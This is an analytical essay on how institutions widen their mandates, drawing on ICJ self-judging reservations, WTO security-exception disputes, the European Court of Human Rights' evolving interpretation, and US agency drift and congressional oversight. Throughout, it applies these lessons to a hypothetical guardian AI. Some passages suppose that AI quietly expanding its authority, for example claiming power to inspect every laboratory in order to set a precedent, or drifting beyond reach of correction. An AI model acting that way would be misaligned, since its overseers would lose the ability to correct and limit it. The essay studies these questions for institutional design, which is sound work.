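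France came to regret its self-judging reservation. French investors held bonds that Norway and two Norwegian banks had issued between 1885 and 1909, and France said that the borrowers had to repay them at their value in gold. Norway had no such reservation of its own, but states accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice on a reciprocal basis, so each may rely on the other's reservations. Norway invoked France's reservation and declared the dispute a domestic matter. In the *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the Court found by twelve votes to three that it had no jurisdiction. It did not consider whether the reservation was valid, since neither government had disputed it.

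The British judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought the Court should have examined whether the clause was valid. His *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht* calls it an "automatic reservation" because it takes effect as soon as a government invokes it. He argued that it conflicted with Article 36(6), under which the Court settles such disputes, and that a state that decides for itself whether it is bound has not accepted a legal obligation. He concluded that the reservation was too important to France's acceptance to be cut out, so the whole acceptance was void and the Court still had no jurisdiction. The French judge, Jules Basdevant, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Basdevant* that he had the "most serious doubts" about treating Norway's bare statement as enough.

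Norway seemed embarrassed by the argument. Lauterpacht (1957), in *Norwegian Loans*, noticed that Norway had raised the reservation only as a fallback and then hardly mentioned it again. He put this down to a government's reluctance to win by simply asserting its will. France gave up its reservation in 1959, which suggests that reciprocity can discourage such clauses. But reciprocity works only where the parties are in similar positions, and communities under a guardian AI would have nothing comparable to invoke against the AI.

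### Security and trade

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have argued for years about whether one of its clauses is self-judging. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, first drafted in 1947, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must fall under one of three headings: nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, or "war or other emergency in international relations". On the narrowest reading of "which it considers", the member decides only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential interests are, and the widest lets it decide whether there is an emergency as well.

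The first ruling came in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO case that Ukraine brought after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail. Russia argued that its measures were beyond review. The panel, chaired by Georges Abi-Saab, one of the appeal judges in *Tadić*, again began from the inherent power of judges to determine their own jurisdiction. It rejected the widest reading because a list of permitted circumstances would be useless if each member could decide for itself that they existed. It reasoned that outsiders can check whether there is a war or emergency, and that ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count. The panel left the necessity of the measures largely to Russia, requiring only a plausible link to the emergency. It found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine was an emergency and that Russia had broken no rule.

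The founding debates mostly support the panel. The American delegation, which proposed the clause, had debated in 1947 whether each country should interpret it for itself, and voted against the idea. One delegate would rather have dropped the planned trade charter than included such an escape. However, the delegation also told other countries that nobody could call an action under the exception a violation, although a member harmed by it could seek some form of redress. That remark gives some support to the Biden administration's later view that the right remedy is compensation.

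In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against the American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported that the panels found no war or other emergency that could justify the tariffs. USTR (2022), the American trade office, answered that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" members on security. Another panel that month rejected an American rule requiring a "China" label on goods from Hong Kong. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) noted that the United States appealed both sets of rulings in January 2023. The Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeals, because the United States had blocked every appointment. According to the law-firm alert *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, the appeals put the disputes on hold indefinitely and left the tariffs in place.

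In 2023, two WTO panels ruled against China and Turkey for retaliating against the same US tariffs. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) described a conflict with the earlier rulings, because the panel in Turkey's case accepted that the tariffs were security measures. But that panel only had to decide which article the United States had acted under, not whether the article justified the tariffs.

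The United States now wants members to formally adopt the widest reading. Under its March 2026 proposal, quoted in *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception. The United States argues that litigation is futile because no government will drop a measure it thinks necessary for its security. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in 2024 but stressed that an injured member could claim compensation, a point the 2026 passage on security omits. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, warns that the change would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy, which most developing countries could not use. Ministers met in Cameroon later in March 2026 and closed without agreement on their core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14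 in Yaoundé* (2026).

The United States has much of what it wants in practice, since any WTO member that loses a dispute can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges. On 24 November 2026 it blocked a proposal from 132 members to fill the vacancies, the 102nd time they had put it forward. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected because the Appellate Body had, in its view, created new rights and obligations, with 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Whether or not this complaint about jurisdiction creep is justified, blocking appointments has stopped the Appellate Body from deciding any appeals, including those that everyone agrees are within its jurisdiction.

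### Self-judging by the enforcer

In these disputes, states used self-judging clauses to avoid review by judges. If an enforcer had such a clause, it would remove the limits on the enforcer's own power. The Security Council has something close to this, since it determines for itself whether there is a threat to the peace.

Suppose a guardian AI may use force "when an attack is being prepared". A reviewer could examine the evidence and find that no attack was being prepared. If the text read "when it considers that an attack is being prepared", the reviewer could ask only whether the AI had sincerely thought so. The panel in the Russian case suggests a better division, in which the AI has some discretion over what response is necessary, but an outside body decides whether the circumstances that permit a response exist. Giving the communities a self-judging clause would cause a different problem,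 because a community that could refuse any inspection it considered a threat to its security could hide a bioweapons laboratory.

### Courts that declined

It is tempting to conclude that a body that judges its own limits will always widen them. The International Court of Justice is a good counterexample, because it has often turned cases away:

- In *Monetary Gold* (1954) it refused to decide who should receive gold looted from Rome, because the answer depended on whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania was not a party.
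- In 1966 it dismissed a challenge to South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest in the matter.
- In 1996 it declined to advise the World Health Organization on whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because that question fell outside the organisation's mandate.
- In 2016 it rejected the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament, again on a casting vote, because it saw no existing legal dispute between them.

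The main reason is probably that the Court depends on consent. Charney observes that few disputes reach it with the current agreement of every party. In the rest, the state that sues must rely on consent that its opponent gave earlier, often in general terms. If judges interpret that consent too broadly, states may withdraw it. France withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1974, during a case about its nuclear tests, and the United States did so after losing to Nicaragua on jurisdiction. But the Court's cautious decision in 1966 also lost it the trust of many newly independent states, which suspected it of protecting a white minority government.

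A guardian AI's principals could not withdraw in this way, so it would lack the Court's strongest reason for restraint. It might still decline cases if its makers had trained it to, or if the text set conditions as definite as Albania's absence from the courtroom.

An institution can also expand its mandate through a decision not to act. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the US Supreme Court said it could not order the government to deliver a judge's commission, because the law that let people bring such cases directly to the Court was unconstitutional. The Court gave up a minor power but established a much larger one, the power to strike down acts of Congress. President Jefferson's administration had won the case, so it had no order to defy. Similarly, the appeal judges in *Tadić* claimed the power to review the Security Council's actions but upheld what it had done, and Russia won the trade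 dispute in which the panel first asserted its right to review security measures. A guardian AI might announce that its mandate allowed it to inspect every private laboratory, then decide that no inspection was needed that year. Few people would protest, and the AI would have a precedent if it later decided to inspect.

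## When does updating a rights treaty become a change of mandate?

The European Convention on Human Rights, which twelve governments signed in 1950, is made up mostly of short, generally worded promises. Article 3 bans torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. The drafters did not define these terms. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides what they mean for the 46 members of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union.

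The judges use two doctrines that usually have opposite effects. Under living-instrument interpretation, they read the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so a practice that was lawful in 1950 can become a violation without any amendment. The margin of appreciation is the discretion the Court leaves each state in applying a right.

### The birch and the schoolbook

In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency with its own parliament, sentenced 15-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978) records the islanders' strong support for the punishment. England, Wales and Scotland had abolished it in 1948, but the island's parliament voted 31 to 1 in 1977 to keep it, and 31,000 of about 45,000 voters signed a petition in its favour. Tyrer himself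 tried to withdraw the complaint, but the commission that then screened cases refused to let him because the case raised "questions of a general character".

The judges held by six votes to one that the birching was degrading. They called the Convention "a living instrument" and said they could not help being affected by commonly accepted standards of punishment among its members. Their evidence for those standards was a remark that most members appeared not to use judicial beatings. The British judge, Gerald Fitzmaurice, dissented. He admitted that his view might be influenced by his own schooling, in which beatings were normal. Many of the Convention's drafters had probably had a similar education.

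The Court had set out the margin of appreciation two years earlier, in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). English courts had convicted the publisher Richard Handyside over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren that included a chapter on sex and circulated freely in much of Europe. The judges found no breach of free expression. They saw no uniform European idea of morals, and thought national authorities better placed than an international court to judge what their own society required, though the Court kept the power to review those judgments.

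### Counting the members

The Court often looks for a European consensus when choosing between change and deference. It allows states a narrow margin if most members have changed their laws in the same direction, and a wide one if members are divided. In 1981 the judges relied partly on reforms elsewhere when they ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men.

This ties the Convention's meaning to what its members do, but only loosely, because the judges decide what counts. In 2002 they required Britain to recognise the new gender of transsexual people, after refusing three times since 1986. They cited an international trend, although European states still had no common approach. In 2010 they let Ireland keep its near-total ban on abortion, even though most members allowed abortion on wider grounds.

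The death penalty is the clearest case of change with the members' agreement. Article 2 of the Convention expressly permitted it. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), Amnesty International argued that European standards had evolved and Article 3 now forbade it. The Court rejected this argument because governments were already addressing the death penalty through an optional protocol, which suggested that they wanted to change the text by the normal method. By 2010 all but two members had signed a later protocol that bans executions even in wartime, and all but three of those had ratified it. Based on this written consent and the members' practice, the Court then concluded that they had, in effect, amended Article 2.

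A guardian AI could use consensus to update its rules. If forty of fifty communities came to treat hostile propaganda as a form of attack, the AI might apply that definition to all fifty. The other ten would then live under a rule they had never accepted, which a pluralist framework is supposed to prevent. The Court can partly answer this objection because its members joined to share a common minimum of rights, whereas communities under a night watchman would have joined to stay different.

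### From a waste plant to the climate

The Convention does not mention the environment. The Court reached climate policy through Article 8, in steps that each looked modest:

- In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), a case about an unmarried mother's legal ties to her daughter, it held that "respect" for family life can require a state to act as well as to refrain from interfering.
- In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), it applied this duty to fumes from a privately run waste plant a few metres from a family's home.
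- In *Cordella v. Italy* (2019), about 160 people living around the Taranto steelworks won a similar case, so the duty now covered a whole polluted area.

The judges also refused some extensions. In 2003 they rejected a complaint about night flights at Heathrow and said in another case that the Convention gives no general protection to the environment as such.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued before the European Court of Human Rights that heatwaves endangered their health and that their government was doing too little about climate change. Four women also sued individually. The earlier cases had involved an identifiable local source of pollution, but here the harm came from emissions all over the world, and no Swiss measure alone could prevent it. The judges held that climate change was different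 enough to need its own approach. According to the court registry's summary of the case, Article 8 now includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on people's lives, health and well-being.

The Court gave states a narrow margin of appreciation over whether to aim for adequate cuts in emissions, because they had already accepted that goal in climate agreements, but a wide margin over how to make the cuts. Switzerland had still exceeded its margin because it had not quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its own target for 2020. Swiss voters had rejected a stricter climate law in 2021, but the Court said that a democratic majority cannot disregard the rule of law.

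Sixteen judges found a violation of Article 8. Tim Eicke, the British judge, disagreed and accepted only that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. He argued that the majority had created a new right and had gone beyond what the Court may legitimately do by interpretation. The Convention lets "victims" complain, and the association won even though none of the four individual women met the Court's test for victim status. Eicke also feared that lawsuits would distract governments from cutting emissions.

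The Court was more cautious in a second climate case that day. It refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 countries other than Portugal over emissions, because that would have extended those countries' duties to people almost anywhere.

Switzerland's parliament objected to the ruling and urged the government to take no further action on it. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, still considered the Swiss response insufficient and asked for another report in 2026, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

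### Did the members accept these duties?

A treaty read only as it was understood in 1950 would protect people badly. At the time, several of the original signatories imprisoned men for having sex with men, and some executed criminals. If "degrading" covered only what officials of that time found degrading, the Court would have to apply their prejudices to people born long afterwards. The drafters could have listed forbidden punishments, but they chose a general word and left judges to apply it. Members have also had chances to object. About half of them joined after 1989, when the living-instrument doctrine was already well known, and in the 1990s every member ratified a protocol that made the Court's jurisdiction compulsory.

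However, a state that reforms its own law has not agreed that its neighbours must do the same, or that it can never undo the reform. A parliament can usually reverse its own statute, but reversing the Court's reading of the Convention takes a protocol that every member ratifies. Consensus can therefore turn free national choices into a lasting duty for every member. The Isle of Man had kept the birch by an open democratic decision, and other countries' parliaments had never voted on whether it should.

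The two arguments are stronger in some cases than in others. *Tyrer* fits the text easily, whatever the drafters thought about birching. The death penalty ruling contradicted the original text but had the best evidence of later consent. *KlimaSeniorinnen* is the most open to the charge of jurisdiction creep, because governments had declined repeated requests from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly to add a right to a healthy environment. They did accept climate goals in the Paris Agreement, but that treaty lets each country set its own contribution and gives no court the power to enforce it.

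### From Brighton to Chișinău

Governments began organised resistance well before the climate ruling. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the Court ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by prisoners, which infuriated politicians in both main British parties. In April 2012 Britain used its chairmanship of the Council of Europe to secure the Brighton Declaration, in which the members called for more deference to national authorities. Protocol 15 then added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble, "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court, but did not mention the living-instrument doctrine. It also cut the time limit for complaints from six months to four. Every member had to ratify the protocol, so it took effect only in August 2021.

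Migration caused the next dispute. In May 2025 nine governments, led by Italy and Denmark, published a letter arguing that the Court had extended the Convention beyond its original intentions. Gauci's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* recounts that they thought the Court was protecting the "wrong people". That December, 27 states signed a joint statement asking for rights to be rebalanced, and all 46 member states agreed to draft a common text.

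The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states adopted the *Déclaration de Chişinău* (2026) by consensus in Moldova's capital on 15 May 2026. They reaffirm that the ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment is absolute, but add that the threshold for such treatment must stay high and should not needlessly hinder deportations. They also say the European Court of Human Rights should need strong reasons to overrule national courts that have properly weighed a foreigner's family life against public safety. They describe the "instrumentalisation" of migration, in which a hostile state pushes people across a border to destabilise its neighbour, and ask for the Court's guidance on it.

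The ministers twice call the Convention a living instrument. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, calls this "reversed dynamism", because governments were using the doctrine that had expanded migrants' rights to argue for limiting them. He also explains that 46 states managed to agree because the drafting committee collected the most restrictive statements from the Court's judgments, so governments could criticise the Court's direction without rejecting any of its rulings.

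The Declaration has no binding force. In Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*, David Blundell, a British barrister, also doubts that it counts as the kind of agreement that guides treaty interpretation, partly because the Court had no role in drafting it. That reason is weak, since what matters in treaty law is a shared understanding among the parties, not the judges. A better reason is that the ministers mostly restated existing case law and asked for guidance, which is hard to read as an agreement on a new meaning. But Blundell expects public authorities to cite the text in court as evidence of a European consensus. Gauci notes that earlier declarations dealt mainly with procedure and institutions, while this one addressed what the rights mean, at a time when relevant cases were before the Court.

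### Three judgments about Belarus

The Court ruled on three of those cases on 24 November 2026. Groups of Afghans, Iraqi Kurds and Cubans had tried to enter Poland, Latvia and Lithuania from Belarus, which was encouraging or forcing migrants to cross the border. All complained that border authorities had sent them back without examining their requests for protection.

Until then, a state that sent an asylum seeker to a third country without examining the claim had to check whether that country had an adequate asylum procedure. The European Court of Human Rights' *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026) explains that this check no longer applies when the third country is instrumentalising migration. Border authorities must instead look for people who are evidently vulnerable, for example because of age or illness, and people who have specific grounds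 for claiming that return would evidently expose them to a real and immediate risk of death or serious ill-treatment. The second group must normally produce some evidence.

Under this rule, the Iraqi children whom Latvia had sent back and the relatives accompanying them won, but the other adults in that case lost. One Afghan won against Poland because the Court had issued an urgent order protecting the applicant before the removal. The Cubans lost by eleven votes to six, although Lithuania had given them refugee status in 2023 (Heri 2026, *On Instrumentalizing Migration*). According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas 2026), the majority in the Polish case also limited the Court's reach beyond the border by treating guards who stopped people from crossing at unauthorised points as merely passive, over the dissent of four judges.

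Schmalz (2026) objects in *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* that protection at Europe's borders now goes to people who are visibly vulnerable or very well advised by lawyers. The Polish result gives this complaint some support, because the winning applicant relied on an urgent court order, which is hard to get without legal help.

The governments got much of what they wanted in these cases, which Thym had called a first test of the Declaration, but that doesn't show the Declaration changed the outcome. The applications dated from 2021 and 2022, and in 2020 the Court had already ruled for Spain against migrants who stormed a border fence, partly because of the migrants' own conduct. Heri points out that the Court also defined instrumentalisation slightly more narrowly than the ministers had.

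### Does the Court retreat under pressure?

The Court almost never announces that it is cutting back a right, so a retreat is hard to see in its judgments. Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten, in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), therefore read every separate opinion from the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, between 1998 and 2018. They found that dissents accusing the majority of quietly abandoning earlier case law in a government's favour became significantly more common in the second decade.

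One example is *Scoppola v. Italy*, decided a month after the Brighton meeting. The judges formally upheld their earlier ruling on prisoners' votes but accepted an Italian ban that covered many prisoners, some of them for life. A dissenting judge said this stripped that ruling of "all its bite".

Dissents are imperfect evidence, because a dissenting judge has a reason to accuse the majority of breaking with precedent. Øyvind Stiansen and Voeten, in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020), studied the Court's decisions directly and found growing restraint towards consolidated democracies, the group that had led the recent criticism. Criticism could produce this restraint if governments respond by nominating more cautious judges, or if sitting judges avoid rulings likely to provoke a confrontation.

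The Strasbourg court may also be overruling courts in established democracies less often because they now apply the Convention themselves. If it takes subsidiarity seriously, it should defer to them more even when nobody threatens it. The two studies together make it likely that the Court responded to pressure to some extent, but they cannot show how much of the change came from fear and how much from better national judgments. The Court also did not retreat everywhere, since it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen* twelve years after Brighton.

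### Correction or weaker protection

Governments have a legitimate interest in what their treaty means, but they are also the defendants in every case. In most recent disputes, the people asking for protection were prisoners or foreigners, who often cannot vote. Even a sincere complaint from governments that the Court has gone too far may therefore serve to free them from an inconvenient restraint.

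Protocol 15 deals with this problem fairly well. Its drafters changed the text openly, national parliaments could debate it, and the Court kept the final say. The Chișinău ministers tried to influence what rights mean without any such process. In their favour, Article 3 does not mention deportation. In *Soering*, the Court read into it a ban on returning people to torture, so the governments could say they were asking to limit an addition made by judges. But members had lived with that addition for more than thirty years, and the ministers reaffirmed in Chișinău that Article 3 allows no exceptions.

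Pressure over prisoners' votes looks more like a correction, since the Convention promises free elections without saying who may vote, and members' laws varied widely. The Belarus judgments look more like weaker protection. Someone returned by mistake may be killed or seriously abused, and that harm can't be undone.

The makers of a guardian AI would have to decide in advance how it should treat a statement like the one from Chișinău. If it ignored everything short of formal amendment, the night watchman's consensus rule would protect any mistaken reading of its mandate. If it gave weight to political declarations, the governments best able to organise such declarations could gradually loosen the rules meant to restrain them.

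## How do agencies drift from the laws that created them, and can legislatures pull them back?

A legislature passes a law to clean the air or insure the elderly, and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules, inspect factories and pay medical bills. Bureaucratic drift occurs when the agency's policy moves away from what the legislature intended. Unlike courts, which publish their reasons when they widen a mandate, agencies can change course without announcing it. Most research on drift concerns the United States, where Congress often cannot reverse it even when it can see it.

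### Two chambers and an agency

Suppose every possible pollution policy falls on a line from 0 to 100, where a higher number means stricter limits. The House wants 40 and the Senate wants 60, and each prefers policies closer to its own number. They compromise on a statute that sets 50, but the agency that carries it out would prefer 70.

| Policy in force | Distance from House (40) | Distance from Senate (60) | Distance from agency (70) |
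|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the agency issues rules that amount to 60. The House would vote to go back to 50, but the new policy stands because the Senate has exactly what it wanted and no bill can pass without it. Any other policy between 40 and 60 would also stand, because every move away from it would leave one chamber worse off. This situation, in which those who could correct an institution cannot agree on a correction, is called gridlock.

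At 70 the agency would lose this protection, since both chambers would prefer something lower. The Senate would accept anything between 50 and 70, and the House anything between 10 and 70. They would settle between 50 and 60, because above 60 both still gain by going lower. If they choose the midpoint, the new statute sets 55, which is worse for the agency than the 60 it could have kept, so a shrewd agency stops at 60.

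The correction also fails to restore the original deal. Suppose the policy was 20 before the first statute. The chambers could then have agreed on anything between 40 and 60, and splitting the difference gave them 50. After the agency's move to 70, the same legislators with the same opinions end up at 55. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a 1989 law review article by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, concludes more generally that legislators cannot rely on punishing an agency afterwards to restore the bargain it broke, even if they notice every breach.

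Their own version has two policy dimensions and a president who can veto bills, which widens the safe range. If the president wants 75, every policy from 40 to 75 is safe, so the agency can set policy at the 70 it prefers. Presidents also appoint agency heads and can dismiss many of them, so they can move policy without asking either chamber.

The article's main example is air pollution. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1970, and courts then read it to require that places with clean air stay nearly as clean as they were. McCubbins and colleagues argue that the coalition behind the 1970 law had not chosen this policy and could no longer remove it, because too many veto holders preferred the judges' version. In 1977 Congress instead changed how the Environmental Protection Agency makes rules, requiring a fuller written record and a clearer statement of reasons. The drift in this case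 began with judges, who have the same protection as an agency while they stay inside the range.

The model is deliberately simple. Each player knows what the others want, and the game ends after one round. Real agencies return to Congress for money every year, and legislators can pressure them without passing a new statute. But the central result does not depend on the agency having an agenda, because an honest misreading that sets policy at 60 is as hard to reverse as a deliberate one.

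The night watchman's mandate could change only by consensus of the major powers, so the safe range would run from the least enforcement any of them wanted to the most. Adding signatories with more varied views would make the founding agreement look more legitimate, but it would also give the AI more room to drift.

### When the legislature changes

Now suppose the agency has kept to 50, but an election moves the House from 40 to 60. Both chambers now want 60, and they can order the agency to move there. Political scientists call this coalitional drift. The people who made the original bargain have lost it, though the agency has done nothing wrong. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) points out that a new majority may not amend the law at all, because it can use hearings and budgets to make the agency apply the old text differently.

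Whether anyone should object depends on how the change happens. A new majority uses its authority openly when it passes a new statute, but if it privately pressures an agency instead, it changes what the law does without the vote an amendment would need.

Legislators can limit both kinds of drift by pushing agencies to finish rules while the majority's allies are still in charge. MacDonald and McGrath examined American laws passed between 1995 and 2014 and found that Congress set more deadlines for agency rules when one party held both chambers and the presidency. Using records of rulemaking from 1997 to 2014, they also found that agencies finished their rules faster in such periods, and faster still under a deadline.

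Other protections involve a trade-off. A legislature can make an agency independent to protect the deal behind a law from later legislatures, but those legislatures then find it harder to correct the agency. The night watchman's consensus rule is an extreme case of this trade-off.

### Patrols and alarms

Legislators can only correct what they know about. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways legislators find out. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their auditors routinely inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens, companies and interest groups complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms, whereas scholars had taken the shortage of patrols as proof that Congress neglected its duty.

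Patrols take time from politicians and their staff, and much of what they inspect turns out to be fine. They can also miss a violation outside the sample. When an agency answers to several committees, each may leave the patrolling to the others. The great advantage of patrols is that they can find harm nobody has reported.

In fire-alarm oversight, the people affected do most of the monitoring at their own expense, and legislators earn gratitude by helping them. Interpol's commission for handling complaints about its files is one such alarm. But somebody has to notice the harm, know where to complain and have the means to do it. A trade association will object to a costly rule within days, while people who breathe slightly dirtier air may never connect it with a decision in Washington. Alarms can also be false, and they usually come after the damage has begun. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight*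 (2016) describes fire-alarm oversight as what follows when something goes really wrong in the executive branch.

An alarm is also useless if nobody can respond. In the example above, the House could receive a thousand justified complaints about the move to 60 and still be unable to pass a bill.

This makes it hard to tell a well-controlled agency from a neglected one. Legislators rarely need to hold hearings when officials behave for fear of punishment, but they also rarely hold them when they have lost interest. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran made this point about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, in an article available online from the Cato Institute. In the late 1970s many people in Congress called the FTC a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran found that its activism had matched the wishes of the senators who supervised it, until most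 of them left the subcommittee and less sympathetic senators replaced them. On their account, the FTC's apparent runaway behavior was largely coalitional drift.

### Do hearings work?

Ban and Hill (2025), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, tested whether hearings change what agencies do. They measured improper payments, meaning money that an agency should not have paid or paid in the wrong amount, because these can be compared across agencies and both parties want fewer of them. Improper payments came to $247 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, and Congress has passed five laws and held scores of hearings to reduce them.

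The study compares changes in the error rate from 2000 to 2021 between agencies whose officials had to testify and agencies whose officials did not, allowing for lasting differences between agencies and for events that affected all of them in a given year. After a hearing, the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for agencies and about 0.17 for individual programmes. The rate tended to rise in the year of the hearing itself, though that estimate is very uncertain. Ban and Hill think officials had just started to look harder for errors.

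They call the effect real but small. For a highway construction programme with $49 billion in spending and $697 million in improper payments, it would save about $99 million. Across programmes, the average error rate rose from 4.0 per cent in 2005 to 5.9 per cent in 2021, despite the attention.

The evidence is less settled than that conclusion suggests. When Ban and Hill instead compared the average rate before and after a hearing, they found a drop of about 1.5 percentage points, which is substantial compared with an average of 5.9. But they found no clear effect when they used a newer statistical method that avoids comparing agencies with others that had already had hearings. *Congress in the Administrative State*, a law review article, still concludes that oversight hearings have a significant impact on agencies.

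Improper payments are also a poor measure of drift, because an agency that pays the wrong people is usually careless, badly equipped or the victim of fraud, not pursuing a policy of its own. But they show how oversight performs without the main obstacle in the drift model, disagreement among the principals, since nobody in Congress wants more improper payments. If oversight struggles when the principals all agree, it will probably do worse when some of them like what the agency is doing.

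### Stacking the deck

McCubbins and colleagues think legislators try to steer agencies in advance, because later corrections come late and miss their target. If legislators know exactly what they want, they can write it into the statute. Often they don't know, for example when the right limit on a chemical depends on research nobody has done yet. But they do know whom they want the law to help, so they choose procedures that favour those groups, a technique known as deck-stacking.

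One method is to control what information the agency needs and who supplies it, for example by setting the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, so missing evidence keeps the drug off the market. Under the chemicals law of the time, regulators had to show that a product was dangerous before they could restrict it. An agency also depends less on what industry tells it if it has money to do its own research and help poorly organised groups take part.

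Delay is the other main method. Under formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with witnesses and cross-examination, and justify its decision on the record. McCubbins and colleagues argue that these steps, which critics consider wasteful, warn Congress in time to stop an agency from presenting it with a finished policy and new beneficiaries. While the old policy is still in force, its supporters only have to block the change. In the numerical example, the House can defend 50 far more easily than recover it.

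If an agency is well stacked in favour of certain groups, its policy should change when those groups change their minds, without Congress having to pass another law. This is uncomfortably close to capture. An outsider who saw a farm agency doing whatever farmers wanted could not tell whether it had been captured or was working as designed without knowing what the coalition that passed the law had intended.

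Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tested deck-stacking using a reform of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare had based doctors' fees largely on what they customarily charged. Costs rose quickly, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare*, observers complained that surgery and other technical procedures were overpaid relative to office visits, given the resources each used. Congress ordered a new fee schedule that would shift money towards doctors who mostly see and advise patients. The agency in charge published a draft in 1991, took comments and issued the final version that November.

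Balla found that the agency was more responsive to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to doctors who stood to gain. The reverse should have been true if the comment procedure favoured the groups Congress wanted to help.

This may have happened only because people who are about to lose money have a strong reason to write in. Congress also had not designed the comment procedure to favour family doctors, since it is open to everyone and applies to most federal rules. Balla's result therefore counts against the idea that ordinary procedures by themselves favour the groups Congress wants to help, but it is weaker evidence about procedures tailored to one law. Balla also cautions that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

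Few other studies have tested the theory, which is surprising given its influence. *Agency Design and Political Control*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, reports that there is virtually no empirical work behind the standard claims about agency design. According to Clinton (2012), one reason is that researchers struggle to measure the preferences of agencies and legislators on the same scale. In the worked example, everyone knows that the agency is at 70. In practice, researchers have to estimate its position from its actions, which the model is also supposed to explain.

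### Do officials want more to do?

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of why agencies grow. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), he assumed that officials seek the largest budget they can get, since pay, prestige and promotion tend to come with it. An agency is usually the only supplier of its service and knows the true cost much better than the legislators who fund it. It can therefore offer them a large programme for a large sum, with no smaller option, and get a bigger budget than they would have chosen if they had known the cost.

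The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought agency heads care more about autonomy, meaning a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few enemies. They fight hard for work close to their central mission but avoid work that would divide their supporters, put them in joint ventures or expose them to scandal. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation until his death in 1972, kept it out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that traffickers would bribe his agents. The bureau took on drug cases only in 1982.

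Wilson's argument is stronger. A budget-seeking director would have welcomed the war on drugs, which brought in a lot of money. Under civil service pay scales, most officials also gain little personally when their agency's budget grows, and Niskanen later narrowed his claim to the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like. His point about information still holds, though, because an agency that knows more than its overseers can mislead them to shrink its workload as well as to enlarge it.

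Size may be the wrong thing to watch. *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, an earlier essay by Wilson, distinguishes an administration too large for popular control from an agency whose discretion is not responsive to the public good. An agency can acquire that kind of discretion without hiring anyone. It can also depart from its mandate by refusing work the legislature wanted done.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore attribute drift in international organisations more to professional habit than to money or turf. Staff learn a way of classifying problems and use it to define their job. Governments created the International Monetary Fund in 1944 to support stable exchange rates and lend to countries that had run short of foreign currency. Its economists came to trace these shortages to government spending, subsidies and weak banks, so the fund attached conditions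 about all of these to its loans. When a programme failed, the staff tended to conclude that they had not intervened in enough of the country's economy.

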